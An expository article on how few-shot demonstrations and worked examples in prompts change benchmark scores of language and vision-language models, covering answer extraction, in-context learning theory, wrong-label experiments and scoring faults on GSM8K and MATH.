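# How worked examples in the prompt change capability evaluations of language and vision-language models

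## What demonstrations are and how they entered evaluations

A language model is a program that takes text and continues it one small piece, or token, at a time. Researchers test what these models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers on subjects such as school arithmetic, law and common sense. An evaluator can give the model each question alone or put a few similar questions with their answers before it. Each of these answered questions is called a demonstration, and a demonstration that also shows the steps to the answer is called a worked example.

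Demonstrations can change a model's answers a great deal without changing its weights, the numbers that training produced. This is usually called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described OpenAI's model GPT-3, made the term common.

### From a question to a score

MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, shows the simplest way to use demonstrations in an evaluation. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the prompt opens with a line that announces multiple-choice questions on a subject such as high school mathematics. Up to five solved questions follow, then the test question with its four options, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the scorers take whichever of A, B,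 C and D has the highest probability as its choice. This gives an answer to every question without the model writing any text. Accuracy is the share of questions where the choice matches the key.

Open questions take more steps to score. The model writes a full response, and a procedure called answer extraction finds the final answer in it, for instance by searching for a set phrase or for the last number. A program then checks that answer against the key. Extraction sometimes misses a correct answer written in an unexpected form, which lowers the score.

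The evaluation protocol is the set of choices that determine a score (questions, instructions, demonstrations, sampling, answer extraction and scoring). A prompt's template is the wording, labels and separators that connect its parts.

### One question in three forms

Here is a short arithmetic question as a zero-shot prompt, that is, one with no demonstrations:

```
Question: A box holds 6 eggs. Mara buys 4 boxes and breaks
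5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?
Answer:
```

The same question as a two-shot prompt, with answers only:

```
Question: A bus carries 18 people. 7 get off and 4 get on.
How many people are on the bus?
Answer: 15

Question: A book has 50 pages. Tom reads 12 pages a day for
3 days. How many pages are left?
Answer: 14

Question: A box holds 6 eggs. Mara buys 4 boxes and breaks
5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?
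Answer:
```

And as a two-shot prompt with worked steps:

```
Question: A bus carries 18 people. 7 get off and 4 get on.
How many people are on the bus?
Answer: 18 - 7 = 11 people stay on. 11 + 4 = 15.
The answer is 15.
```

Question: A book has 50 pages. Tom reads 12 pages a day for
3 days. How many pages are left?
Answer: Tom reads 12 x 3 = 36 pages. 50 - 36 = 14.
The answer is 14.

Question: A box holds 6 eggs. Mara buys 4 boxes and breaks
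5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?
Answer:
```

None of the three contains the number 19. The answers-only prompt shows that a number should follow "Answer:", with no unit or sentence around it. It also encourages the model to produce 19 immediately. The worked prompt encourages the model to write 6 x 4 = 24 first, then subtract 5 from the 24 already in the text. Such written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. The worked prompt also supplies a closing phrase, "The answer is", which makes the answer easy to extract.

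### What different models do with each form

Developers train a base model only to continue text. Given the egg question alone, it may answer, or it may add another question about eggs, since exercise sheets often list one question after another. Brown and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-3 to write news articles. The model often continued the first sentence of a proposed article as if it were a tweet, adding replies. Placing three complete articles in the prompt solved the problem. A base model tends to follow the pattern of its demonstrations, so it gives a bare number if they do and writes out steps if they do. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that examples made multiple-choice results more consistent, particularly for models without instruction tuning, but had no large effect on a subset of strong models.

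An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, so it tries to answer a bare question. It often writes out steps unasked, though it may give an answer before them. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows two models' responses to one bare problem about mixing fruit drinks, picked to bring out the contrast. Mathstral-7B, tuned for multi-step mathematics, numbered its steps and arrived at the correct 15 litres. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, began with 16, reached 15 along the way and then ended on 16 again. Worked examples that put the steps before the answer could help a model like this Llama. Answers-only examples could hurt both models, because a model that copies the format and gives only a number leaves out steps it might otherwise have written.

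Reasoning models are trained to think at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training one on thousands of sample dialogues with a human-like thinking process, then with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and then with more supervised examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. Such a model writes a long chain of thought whichever of the three prompts it gets, so worked steps in the prompt add less. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1.

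Measured results are more mixed than the advice. In *Absurd World* (2026), a reasoning test built on absurd versions of everyday situations, a version of R1 answered every question correctly with no examples and between 88% and 98% with a few, depending on the rules in force. But in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with thirty. A plausible reason is that the line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention of the dataset, which the model can learn from labelled reviews but can't work out by reasoning.

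### How examples became part of testing

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task, changing its weights with thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues wanted to test one 175-billion-parameter base model on dozens of tasks without changing its weights, so they put the task in the prompt. Zero-shot prompts had an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot prompts had one demonstration, and few-shot prompts had as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. For each test question, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. More demonstrations usually helped but not always, so when a task had a separate development set, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best-performing number for the test.

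| Task (accuracy of GPT-3, %) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: pick the best ending for a text | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA: factual questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Remove symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

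The gains range from almost nothing to nearly 59 points, and they probably do not all have the same cause. LAMBADA requires exactly one word, the last of a sentence, but a model that merely continues text has no indication of this and also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the few-shot version as a fill-in-the-blank task, and several examples were enough to convey the one-word requirement. One example did worse than none, which they suggest may be because the model needs several to recognise the pattern. They suspect that examples helped on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of its answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. The model could rarely strip symbols out of words without examples, and training text is unlikely to contain that exercise, so they read the gain there as a sign that the model learns the task from the prompt.

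MMLU, released the same year, made the practice easier to repeat by reserving five fixed examples for each subject, so that everyone could use the same ones. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them. Random guessing would score 25%, and the smaller versions scored close to that with or without the examples.

Demonstrations began to include worked steps in 2022, with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper used eight handwritten arithmetic examples, because most of its datasets had no training questions to borrow, and compared results with and without the steps. Adding the steps raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Both prompts held the same eight examples, so the 39-point gain came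 from the steps. Small models did not benefit. LaMDA with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and models of that scale wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Who wrote the steps mattered much less than whether they were included. With LaMDA at 137 billion parameters, versions by three different authors scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, against 6.5% for answers only.

Evaluators gradually settled on customary numbers of examples for common benchmarks. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* names five-shot MMLU and eight-shot GSM8K as the canonical tests of base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still reports its base models this way, with five examples on MMLU, eight on GSM8K, four on the competition problems of MATH, 25 on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified and none on the programming tasks of HumanEval. *MobileMoE* (2026), on models for phones and similar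 devices, applies what it calls "standard few-shot settings" to both base and instruction-tuned versions, although developers of instruction-tuned models had mostly switched to zero-shot tests by early 2025.

Evaluators can choose other numbers. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses four examples on GSM8K, and ten on HellaSwag, where *DeepSeek-V4* uses none. The content of the examples can also vary when their number stays the same. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU, keeps five examples per subject but adds worked steps to them. *Limite 1B* (2026) keeps the usual eight for GSM8K but writes them in the style of MATH. With that prompt, a base model scored 80.5% and a merged version of the same model scored 63.5%. The developers suspect that the merged version is more sensitive to ill-suited examples. A reader who saw only "GSM8K, 8-shot" beside the two scores would think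 the merged version was far worse at arithmetic.

### Demonstrations with images

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Software turns each image into a sequence of tokens and inserts it at the image's place in the prompt, so a prompt with demonstrations can alternate images and text. A two-shot counting prompt might contain a photograph of three cups with the question "How many cups?" and the answer 3, then a photograph of five cups with the same question and the answer 5, and finally the test photograph with the question and a blank for the answer. The image, question and answer in each demonstration can each help or mislead the model.

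*FewMMBench* (2026) tests VLMs in this way with zero, four and eight demonstrations. It chooses them at random, chooses ones whose image and text resemble the test question, or chooses similar ones and adds a written chain of thought. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) use a simpler layout. They give small models trained for the purpose eight pairs of a handwritten character and a label, then a ninth character to label. In one version, they reassign the labels in every sequence, so the answer cannot come from the weights alone and a model that labels the ninth character reliably must have used the pairs. Success on ordinary VLM benchmarks does not guarantee that a model used the demonstrations, since it may already be able to recognize a cup or count to five.

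### The demonstration effect

Let A(k) be a model's accuracy on a benchmark with k demonstrations in the prompt. The demonstration effect at k is

D(k) = A(k) − A(0)

for the same model and the same questions, in percentage points. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and one model gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Correct answers | Accuracy | Demonstration effect |
|---|---|---|---|
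| Zero-shot | 600 | 60% | – |
| Two-shot, answers only | 520 | 52% | −8 |
| Two-shot, worked steps | 710 | 71% | +11 |
| Eight-shot, worked steps | 740 | 74% | +14 |

All four of the model's scores are correct, and its weights were the same in every run. The differences between the scores need not come from chance either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) sets its models to always pick the most likely next token, so the same prompt always returns the same output, and repeating the four runs with that setting would give the same four scores.

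The effect is a net figure. A gain of 140 correct answers could mean that the model newly answered 180 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, or 140 correctly and none incorrectly. These are different findings with different statistical uncertainty. In the first case, the standard error of the 14-point difference is about 1.4 points, so the particular choice of benchmark questions is very unlikely to explain the gain, though it often could explain an effect of one or two points.

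The zero-shot prompt deserves as much care as the few-shot one. On GSM8K, Pushkin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.3% on the bare question and 79.8% after eight worked examples drawn at random from the training set, a gain of 12.5 points. When they gave no examples but started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", it scored 81.4%. Compared with that baseline, the same eight examples lowered the score by 1.6 points. They lowered Mathstral's score against either baseline, and it scored 73.0% with the examples and 83.8% on the bare question.

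Adding five words to the prompt helped this Llama model at least as much as adding eight solved problems, so it could evidently do the arithmetic without demonstrations. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that, for strong models, examples mainly bring the output into the expected format. GPT-3's success at removing symbols from words suggests instead that examples can supply a skill the model did not show without them. In 2020, Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot prompting teaches a model something new or only helps it recognise a task it met in training, and said the answer could vary from task to task. Either process can raise the score, so a higher score with examples does not by itself show which one occurred.

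## Revealing an ability versus teaching one

A demonstration can raise a score in three ways. It can identify the task, for instance by showing that the blank after a film review should be filled with "positive" or "negative" rather than a number of stars. It can elicit an ability by shifting the model towards a method it can already carry out but does not reliably use. This is probably what happened with the Llama model that gained at least as much from "Let's think step by step" as from eight solved problems. Or it can supply information the model lacked, such as the meaning of a word in a language that rarely appears in its training text. One demonstration may do all three at once.

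Readers of a score usually want to predict how the model will perform in other settings. If the demonstrations showed the model which task to do, a clear instruction should work about as well. If they elicited an ability, another prompt or a little further training may elicit it too. If they supplied information, the model will probably keep failing when the prompt omits it.

### In-context learning as inference

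The best-known formal account treats in-context learning as inference about what kind of text the prompt is. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the opening sentences that the text is this kind of biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden feature of a document a concept. Their example prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No biography jumps from person to person like this, but the model can still infer the concept the lines share and put the highest probability on "Polish".

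The model does not have to settle on one concept. It can spread its bets, and its prediction is then an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues write this average as an integral, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes it as a sum. For an evaluation, it helps to think of the concepts as candidate ways of answering:

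P(right answer) = Σ_s w(s) · a(s)

Here s ranges over the ways of answering, a(s) is the model's accuracy when it answers in way s, and w(s) is the weight the model gives to s after reading the prompt. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions either by working in steps, with an accuracy of 0.95, or by naming a number at once, with an accuracy of 0.10. If it works in steps with probability 0.3, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355. If demonstrations raise that probability to 0.8, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. The demonstration effect is 42.5 percentage points, even though the model is no better at either method.

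The weights follow Bayes' rule: the new weight of each way is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the demonstrations under it. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 changes the odds on working in steps from 3:7 to 4:1. For that, the demonstrations have to be about 9.3 times as probable under working in steps as under naming a number. Two demonstrations are enough if each is about three times as probable. More demonstrations of the same strength would give these results:

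| Demonstrations | Weight on working in steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 35.5% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 58.2% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 78.0% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 92.8% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 95.0% |

Real demonstrations differ in strength and overlap in content, but their gains also often flatten after the first few, as in this example. Accuracy here cannot exceed 95%, the accuracy of the better method. Demonstrations can also shift weight toward the worse method. If answers-only examples pushed the weight on working in steps from 0.8 back to 0.3, accuracy would fall by the same 42.5 points.

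The sum gives the chance that an answer sampled from the model's probabilities is right. Many evaluations take the most probable answer instead, which can make the jump larger. Suppose that on one question the stronger way gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, while the weaker way gives it 0.10 and puts nearly all the remaining probability on one wrong answer. If the stronger way's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the most probable answer changes from the wrong one to the right one, so the model goes from being wrong every time to being right every time.

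An evaluator sees only the total accuracy, which would also be 78% if the weights stayed at 0.3 and 0.7 but the demonstrations contained facts that raised the weaker way's accuracy from 0.10 to about 0.71. In general, supplying information raises the accuracies in the sum, while identifying a task and eliciting an ability change the weights. Identifying a task shifts weight between ways that answer different questions about the same text, such as whether a review is favourable and what product it is about, whereas eliciting an ability shifts weight between different methods of answering the same question.

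Each example in a prompt gives evidence about the concept, but the unnatural jumps between examples add noise. Xie and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if the evidence outweighs the noise, the model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. Longer examples also help, because the inputs provide evidence in addition to the answers. The researchers then trained small models on artificial text with this structure, and in-context learning appeared. It failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

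That is what one would expect if demonstrations only select among things a model has already learned. But the proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, so it cannot show that large models only select among those concepts. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the theory describes a result that is harder to explain. GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an invented task with mappings such as sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which are unlikely to occur in training text. The post suggests that a concept may consist of smaller parts, such as a topic and an operation like swapping labels, which a model can combine in new ways. That would be consistent with the theory, but it makes "already learned" a looser description. Theories of this kind can also overestimate how much examples help. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises one by Jiang (2023)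 because it implies that demonstrations always make a prompt less ambiguous, which experiments often contradict.

### Demonstrations with wrong labels

If demonstrations only point to a task the model already knows, their answers need not be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six models, ranging from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, and two methods of computing each model's predictions. Their 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and choosing the best answer to a question. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. In one version the labels were correct, and in another the researchers drew them at random from the possible labels, so a positive review might be labeled "negative".

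Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no demonstrations. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by another 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. They concluded that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that models retrieve a task they already know rather than learn it from the individual examples.

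On many of the classification datasets, however, several set-ups were not significantly better than random guessing, so scrambled labels could hardly lower their scores. There were also exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% in classification when every label was wrong.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined the probabilities behind models' predictions and how those probabilities change as examples are added. Accuracy does not show when a model becomes much less sure of an answer without changing it. Kossen and colleagues found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and that models can learn truly new tasks from the prompt. But the models had trouble fully overcoming their preferences from pretraining.

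Consistently flipped labels, unlike random ones, contain a new rule that a model can learn. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in every demonstration, marking favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the words. Large models tended to follow the swapped labels, so their accuracy against the true labels fell below chance. In this experiment, a lower score indicates that a model learned more from the prompt. A similar conflict between evidence and expectation arises when a vision-language model answers questions about a picture that contradicts common knowledge.

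Pan and colleagues, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), measured the two processes separately. With random labels, a model can do well only by recognising a familiar task. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, such as one for favourable reviews and another for unfavourable ones, it has to learn from the examples what each symbol means. Recognition alone gave respectable accuracy but improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas learning improved with both. Min and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold best for familiar tasks and for models that would now count as small or old. Even the symbol test requires only modest learning, because the demonstrations show which symbol goes with which kind of review, and the model still relies on its existing ability to tell the two kinds apart.

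### Demonstrations that cannot contain the answer

More recent work has tried to build tasks where nothing specific in a demonstration carries over to the test question. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle about a map hidden from the model. In one version, 16 fruits occupy the points of a four-by-four grid. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits, with repeats, in the order a random walk visits them, moving one step at a time. Six pairs of fruits follow, such as lime and cucumber, each showing the same move of two steps across the grid. The model then gets one more fruit and has to name the fruit two steps away.

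The zero-shot prompt is this whole puzzle, because without the six pairs the model could not know which direction to move in. A demonstration is another complete puzzle with its answer, but the fruits are in different places, so knowing what lies next to a lime in a demonstration doesn't help with the test puzzle. An earlier study by Lepori and colleagues tried up to three demonstrations that left every fruit in the same place. Matsutani and colleagues point out that this design might allow copying or elimination from one demonstration to the next.

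Matsutani and colleagues tested three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations improved accuracy on all five map shapes, though the gains gradually levelled off. They helped even when their maps had a different shape from the test map.

To find out why, the researchers examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each token on the way to its prediction. They trained a probe, a simple mathematical read-out, to recover from these numbers which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. So the models had already built a map of the test puzzle from the walk alone, and the demonstrations changed how much they used it. To check this, the researchers erased the map from the hidden states and, as a control, separately erased an unrelated part of the same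 size. Relative to the control, erasing the map hurt performance more with 16 demonstrations than with none. This held in all 15 combinations of model and map shape, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. This is unusually direct evidence of elicitation because it comes from inside the model as well as from its score.

Part of the gain comes from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the final question name 13 of the 16 fruits, and none of these can be the answer. A model that learns this from the demonstrations can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time, compared with one time in 16. To measure the effect of this shortcut, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test puzzle, which destroys the information about neighbours. The small Qwen3 models scored nearly as well as before. The researchers accept that elimination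 accounts for a large part of the improvement, but not all of it. When a model chose one of the three remaining fruits, it was right more than a third of the time, and in larger models this rate rose substantially with more demonstrations. GPT-6.1-Terra, which they ran with its reasoning switched off, passed 80% with 32 demonstrations and did clearly worse on shuffled walks.

Correct answers mattered here, because accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers kept the walks in the demonstrations but replaced the second fruit in each pair with a random one. A model knows what sentiment labels mean from its training text, so it can ignore a few wrong ones. But it has no familiar label for a move of two steps across an unseen grid, and can infer the move only from consistent pairs.

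The study also reports gains on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Each demonstration was a puzzle with a different rule, so it could show how the puzzles work but not the rule needed for the test. The models rarely got a whole grid right, so the researchers scored them by the share of correct cells. Copying the input grid unchanged would score 51% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second, so some of the gain may come from producing a grid of the right size and general appearance.

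### Rules that only the examples contain

The opposite design makes the demonstrations the main source of the rule. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o, nine tasks with as little natural language as possible. One task was to decide whether a certain pattern occurs in a string of letters, and another was to check whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Some prompts described the task, and others contained only examples, up to 100 of them.

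De Wynter borrows a strict definition from learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error stays below a set limit even on inputs that follow a different statistical distribution from the examples. The results were mixed by that standard. Accuracy usually rose with more examples, and the best averages came at 50 to 100, many more than the five or eight that are usual on benchmarks. But accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. It also varied widely between related tasks. The models averaged 94% at best on finding a pattern, where the maximum was 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled one item in 20. They reached only 63% on checking a route out of a maze, although the same simple type of machine can solve both tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form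 of learning, but not a robust one.

Some of the improvement probably did not come from learning the rule. On a yes-or-no task about connecting two parts of a path, models given no task description averaged 9% accuracy with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would give about 50%. The 9% score means that most outputs contained no readable answer, which de Wynter counted as wrong. The rise from 9% to 50% may therefore reflect only that the models learned the answer format, which leaves at most 27 points as evidence that they learned the rule.

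Gains that continue to 50 or 100 examples are hard to explain as a choice between two or three known methods, which should take far fewer examples. Choosing among a very large number of candidate rules could take that many, however, so the results do not show whether the models selected a rule or constructed one. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better on these tasks while remaining brittle when the inputs change.

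### The argument that the ability was already there

When a model does much better with a few examples in the prompt, one natural argument is that the examples only revealed an ability it already had, because the weights did not change and the examples contain too little to teach the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, comes close to this view. It notes that in-context learning leaves a model's parameters unchanged, and it attributes the success of a few examples to knowledge the model already contains.

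Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models give some support for this. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with their base versions. The tuned models' scores without examples correlated significantly with the base models' scores with examples. They infer that instruction tuning and prompt examples draw on the same resource, and that pretraining data limits what either can achieve. The correlation fits that explanation, but tasks that are easy for every model would also tend to produce one.

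A model's weights do not change when it reads worked examples in a prompt, but this rules out only learning that lasts after the prompt is gone. A pocket calculator with a fixed program can fit a line to new data, and a model with fixed weights might similarly carry out a learning procedure on the contents of its prompt. Some researchers have proposed that this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, compared learning from a prompt with gradient descent and found that they change a model's outputs differently, so the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

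So the argument depends on the other premise, that the examples contain too little information to teach the ability. This is convincing for GSM8K, because eight solved word problems could hardly teach arithmetic to a model that couldn't already do it. It is much less convincing when a question requires a particular fact, because a single example can contain that fact.

Translation from a little-documented language is a good test of whether examples reveal an ability or teach one. Komi-Yazva is an endangered Uralic language of the Perm region in Russia. Parshakov (2026), in *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, collected 457 sentences with Russian translations from a 1961 monograph and asked ten models to translate them into Russian. The prompts contained zero, four or eight translated examples. For each test sentence, a program chose the examples that shared the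 most short letter sequences with it. It drew them only from stories outside the test set, which limits how much a model could gain from repeated names and phrases.

Here are the averages over the ten models. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the reference translation, and chrF does the same for short sequences of letters. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Translated sentences in the prompt | chrF | BLEU | Usable outputs (of 457) |
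|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 443 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 12.8 | 454 |
| 8 | 33.0 | 13.2 | 454 |

The 12-point rise in chrF from zero to four examples probably came mostly from words, or parts of words, in the retrieved sentences that the model needed. A model cannot work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word by reasoning if nothing in the context explains it. Identifying the task can explain little of the rise, because the zero-shot prompt already named both languages and told the model to output only a Russian translation. Better formatting cannot explain much either, since the examples added only about ten usable outputs.

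The sentences in the collection average between five and six words, so four examples contain about 22 words of Komi-Yazva. That is far too little to teach anyone the language, but it may be enough to translate one short sentence if a program has picked the examples to match it. The premise is therefore true of the skill as a whole but can still be false for a particular test question. A correct translation does not show that the model already knew the words, and the model will need different examples for the next sentence.

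The models' own knowledge still mattered a lot. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.2 chrF and Qwen3 30B only 18.6, although the retrieval program offered both the same examples. Models may differ in how much they know of related languages such as Komi-Zyrian, and in how well they match words across a pair of sentences. Examples in Komi-Yazva might also elicit existing knowledge by helping a model connect unfamiliar spellings with Komi words it has seen elsewhere.

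Parshakov's design cannot separate these effects because the examples were always the most similar sentences available. Adding prompts with randomly chosen sentence pairs would help, because random pairs show the spelling and storytelling style just as well but seldom contain the words in the test sentence. If random pairs raised scores almost as much, vocabulary would not be the main reason for the gain. If most of the gain disappeared, the retrieved examples were probably supplying words, or whole phrases for the model to copy.

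## Answer format and solution style in mathematics tests

Solved GSM8K problems in the prompt can greatly raise or lower scores, even though, unlike translated sentences, they rarely contain facts that the test question needs. Much of this change depends on whether the scoring program can find the model's answer and on how the model writes out its solution.

### Finding an answer and counting it

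A scoring program normally marks an output wrong if it cannot find an answer in it, so

measured accuracy = r × c

where r is the share of outputs with an answer the program can read, and c is the share of those answers that are correct. Demonstrations that convey only the expected format raise r and leave c alone.

Pushkin and colleagues reported how often a model's answers were in the required format separately from how often those answers were correct. Solutions in GSM8K's training set end with four hash signs and a number, and the researchers' rule-based scorer looked for the last instance of this pattern in each output. After one demonstration, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a valid answer in this format in only 3.5% of its outputs. About 86% of those answers were correct, so the model scored 3.0%. When the researchers showed the model its own solutions again and asked for the final answer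 as a single number, the score rose to 86.9%.

Dividing each rule-based score by the share of valid answers gives c for all three models in the study (all figures in %):

| Demonstrations | Qwen: r | Qwen: c | Llama: r | Llama: c | Mathstral: r | Mathstral: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 86 | 12.7 | 83 | 82.7 | 74 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 84 | 64.3 | 80 | 98.0 | 73 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 88 | 90.0 | 81 | 99.0 | 73 |
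| 8 | 83.9 | 87 | 97.6 | 80 | 99.3 | 74 |
| 16 | 95.4 | 85 | 99.0 | 80 | 99.3 | 73 |

Under the rule-based scorer, Qwen's accuracy rises from 3.0% with one demonstration to 81.1% with sixteen. But c barely changes, and when the model restates its answers, the score falls from 86.9% to 84.5%, so the rise does not appear to reflect rapid learning.

When very few outputs are readable, the accuracy among them can mislead, because they may come from unusually easy questions. Asking again avoids that problem. It left only 0.1% of Qwen's outputs without a valid answer, and the resulting accuracy of 86.9% is close to the 86% among the few readable outputs.

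Unreadable answers are still a problem with recent models. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, which scorers can easily find. On GSM8K, it gave the answer without the box in 31,129 of 38,251 outputs (81%). A strict scorer would have marked all of these wrong, so the researchers used a more tolerant one for their larger models. Human raters checked 215 outputs from other runs that the tolerant scorer had accepted and the strict one had rejected, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

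### A scorer that took the last number

A program can also find an answer but read the wrong number. It then counts a correct solution as a readable mistake, which lowers c. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Cheng, Pan and colleagues, reports this fault in widely used evaluation frameworks such as OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, which typically take the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem. The prompts included an instruction to put the answer in a box, but models often wrote more text after it. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the program recorded 12.

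The study covered instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 series (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), the LLaMA 3 series (1 to 70 billion) and the Gemma 2 series (2 and 9 billion), along with Ministral-8B and two older models. It used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems). Every prompt, even the zero-shot one, contained an instruction to reason step by step.

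Eight worked examples beat none on GSM8K when a faulty scorer took the last number in each response as the answer. The examples ended with a boxed answer and nothing after it, so a model that copied this format put its answer last. When Cheng and colleagues changed the zero-shot scorer to read the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the others. This comparison favored zero-shot prompting, because the few-shot scores still came from the old scorer. Later experiments used the corrected scorer throughout, and eight examples still mostly did no better than none under any of seven methods for choosing them. On GSM8K, the few exceptions in one test beat the zero-shot score by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions. On MATH, nearly every set of examples did worse than none.

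To see which part of an example mattered, the researchers replaced more and more of it with "xxx". They masked the question first, then the question and the solution but not the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Scores fell at each stage, so even the closing phrase alone helped, and with everything masked they returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. These tests used the old scorer, so they show what makes an answer easy to find but provide little evidence about reasoning.

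In a second set of masking tests, which is more informative about reasoning, the researchers kept the example questions intact but replaced half or all of the words in the solutions with "XXX", or shuffled them. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters mostly maintained their accuracy. Attention maps, which show how much each earlier token influences the next one, also showed that the 7-billion-parameter model gave little weight to the examples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

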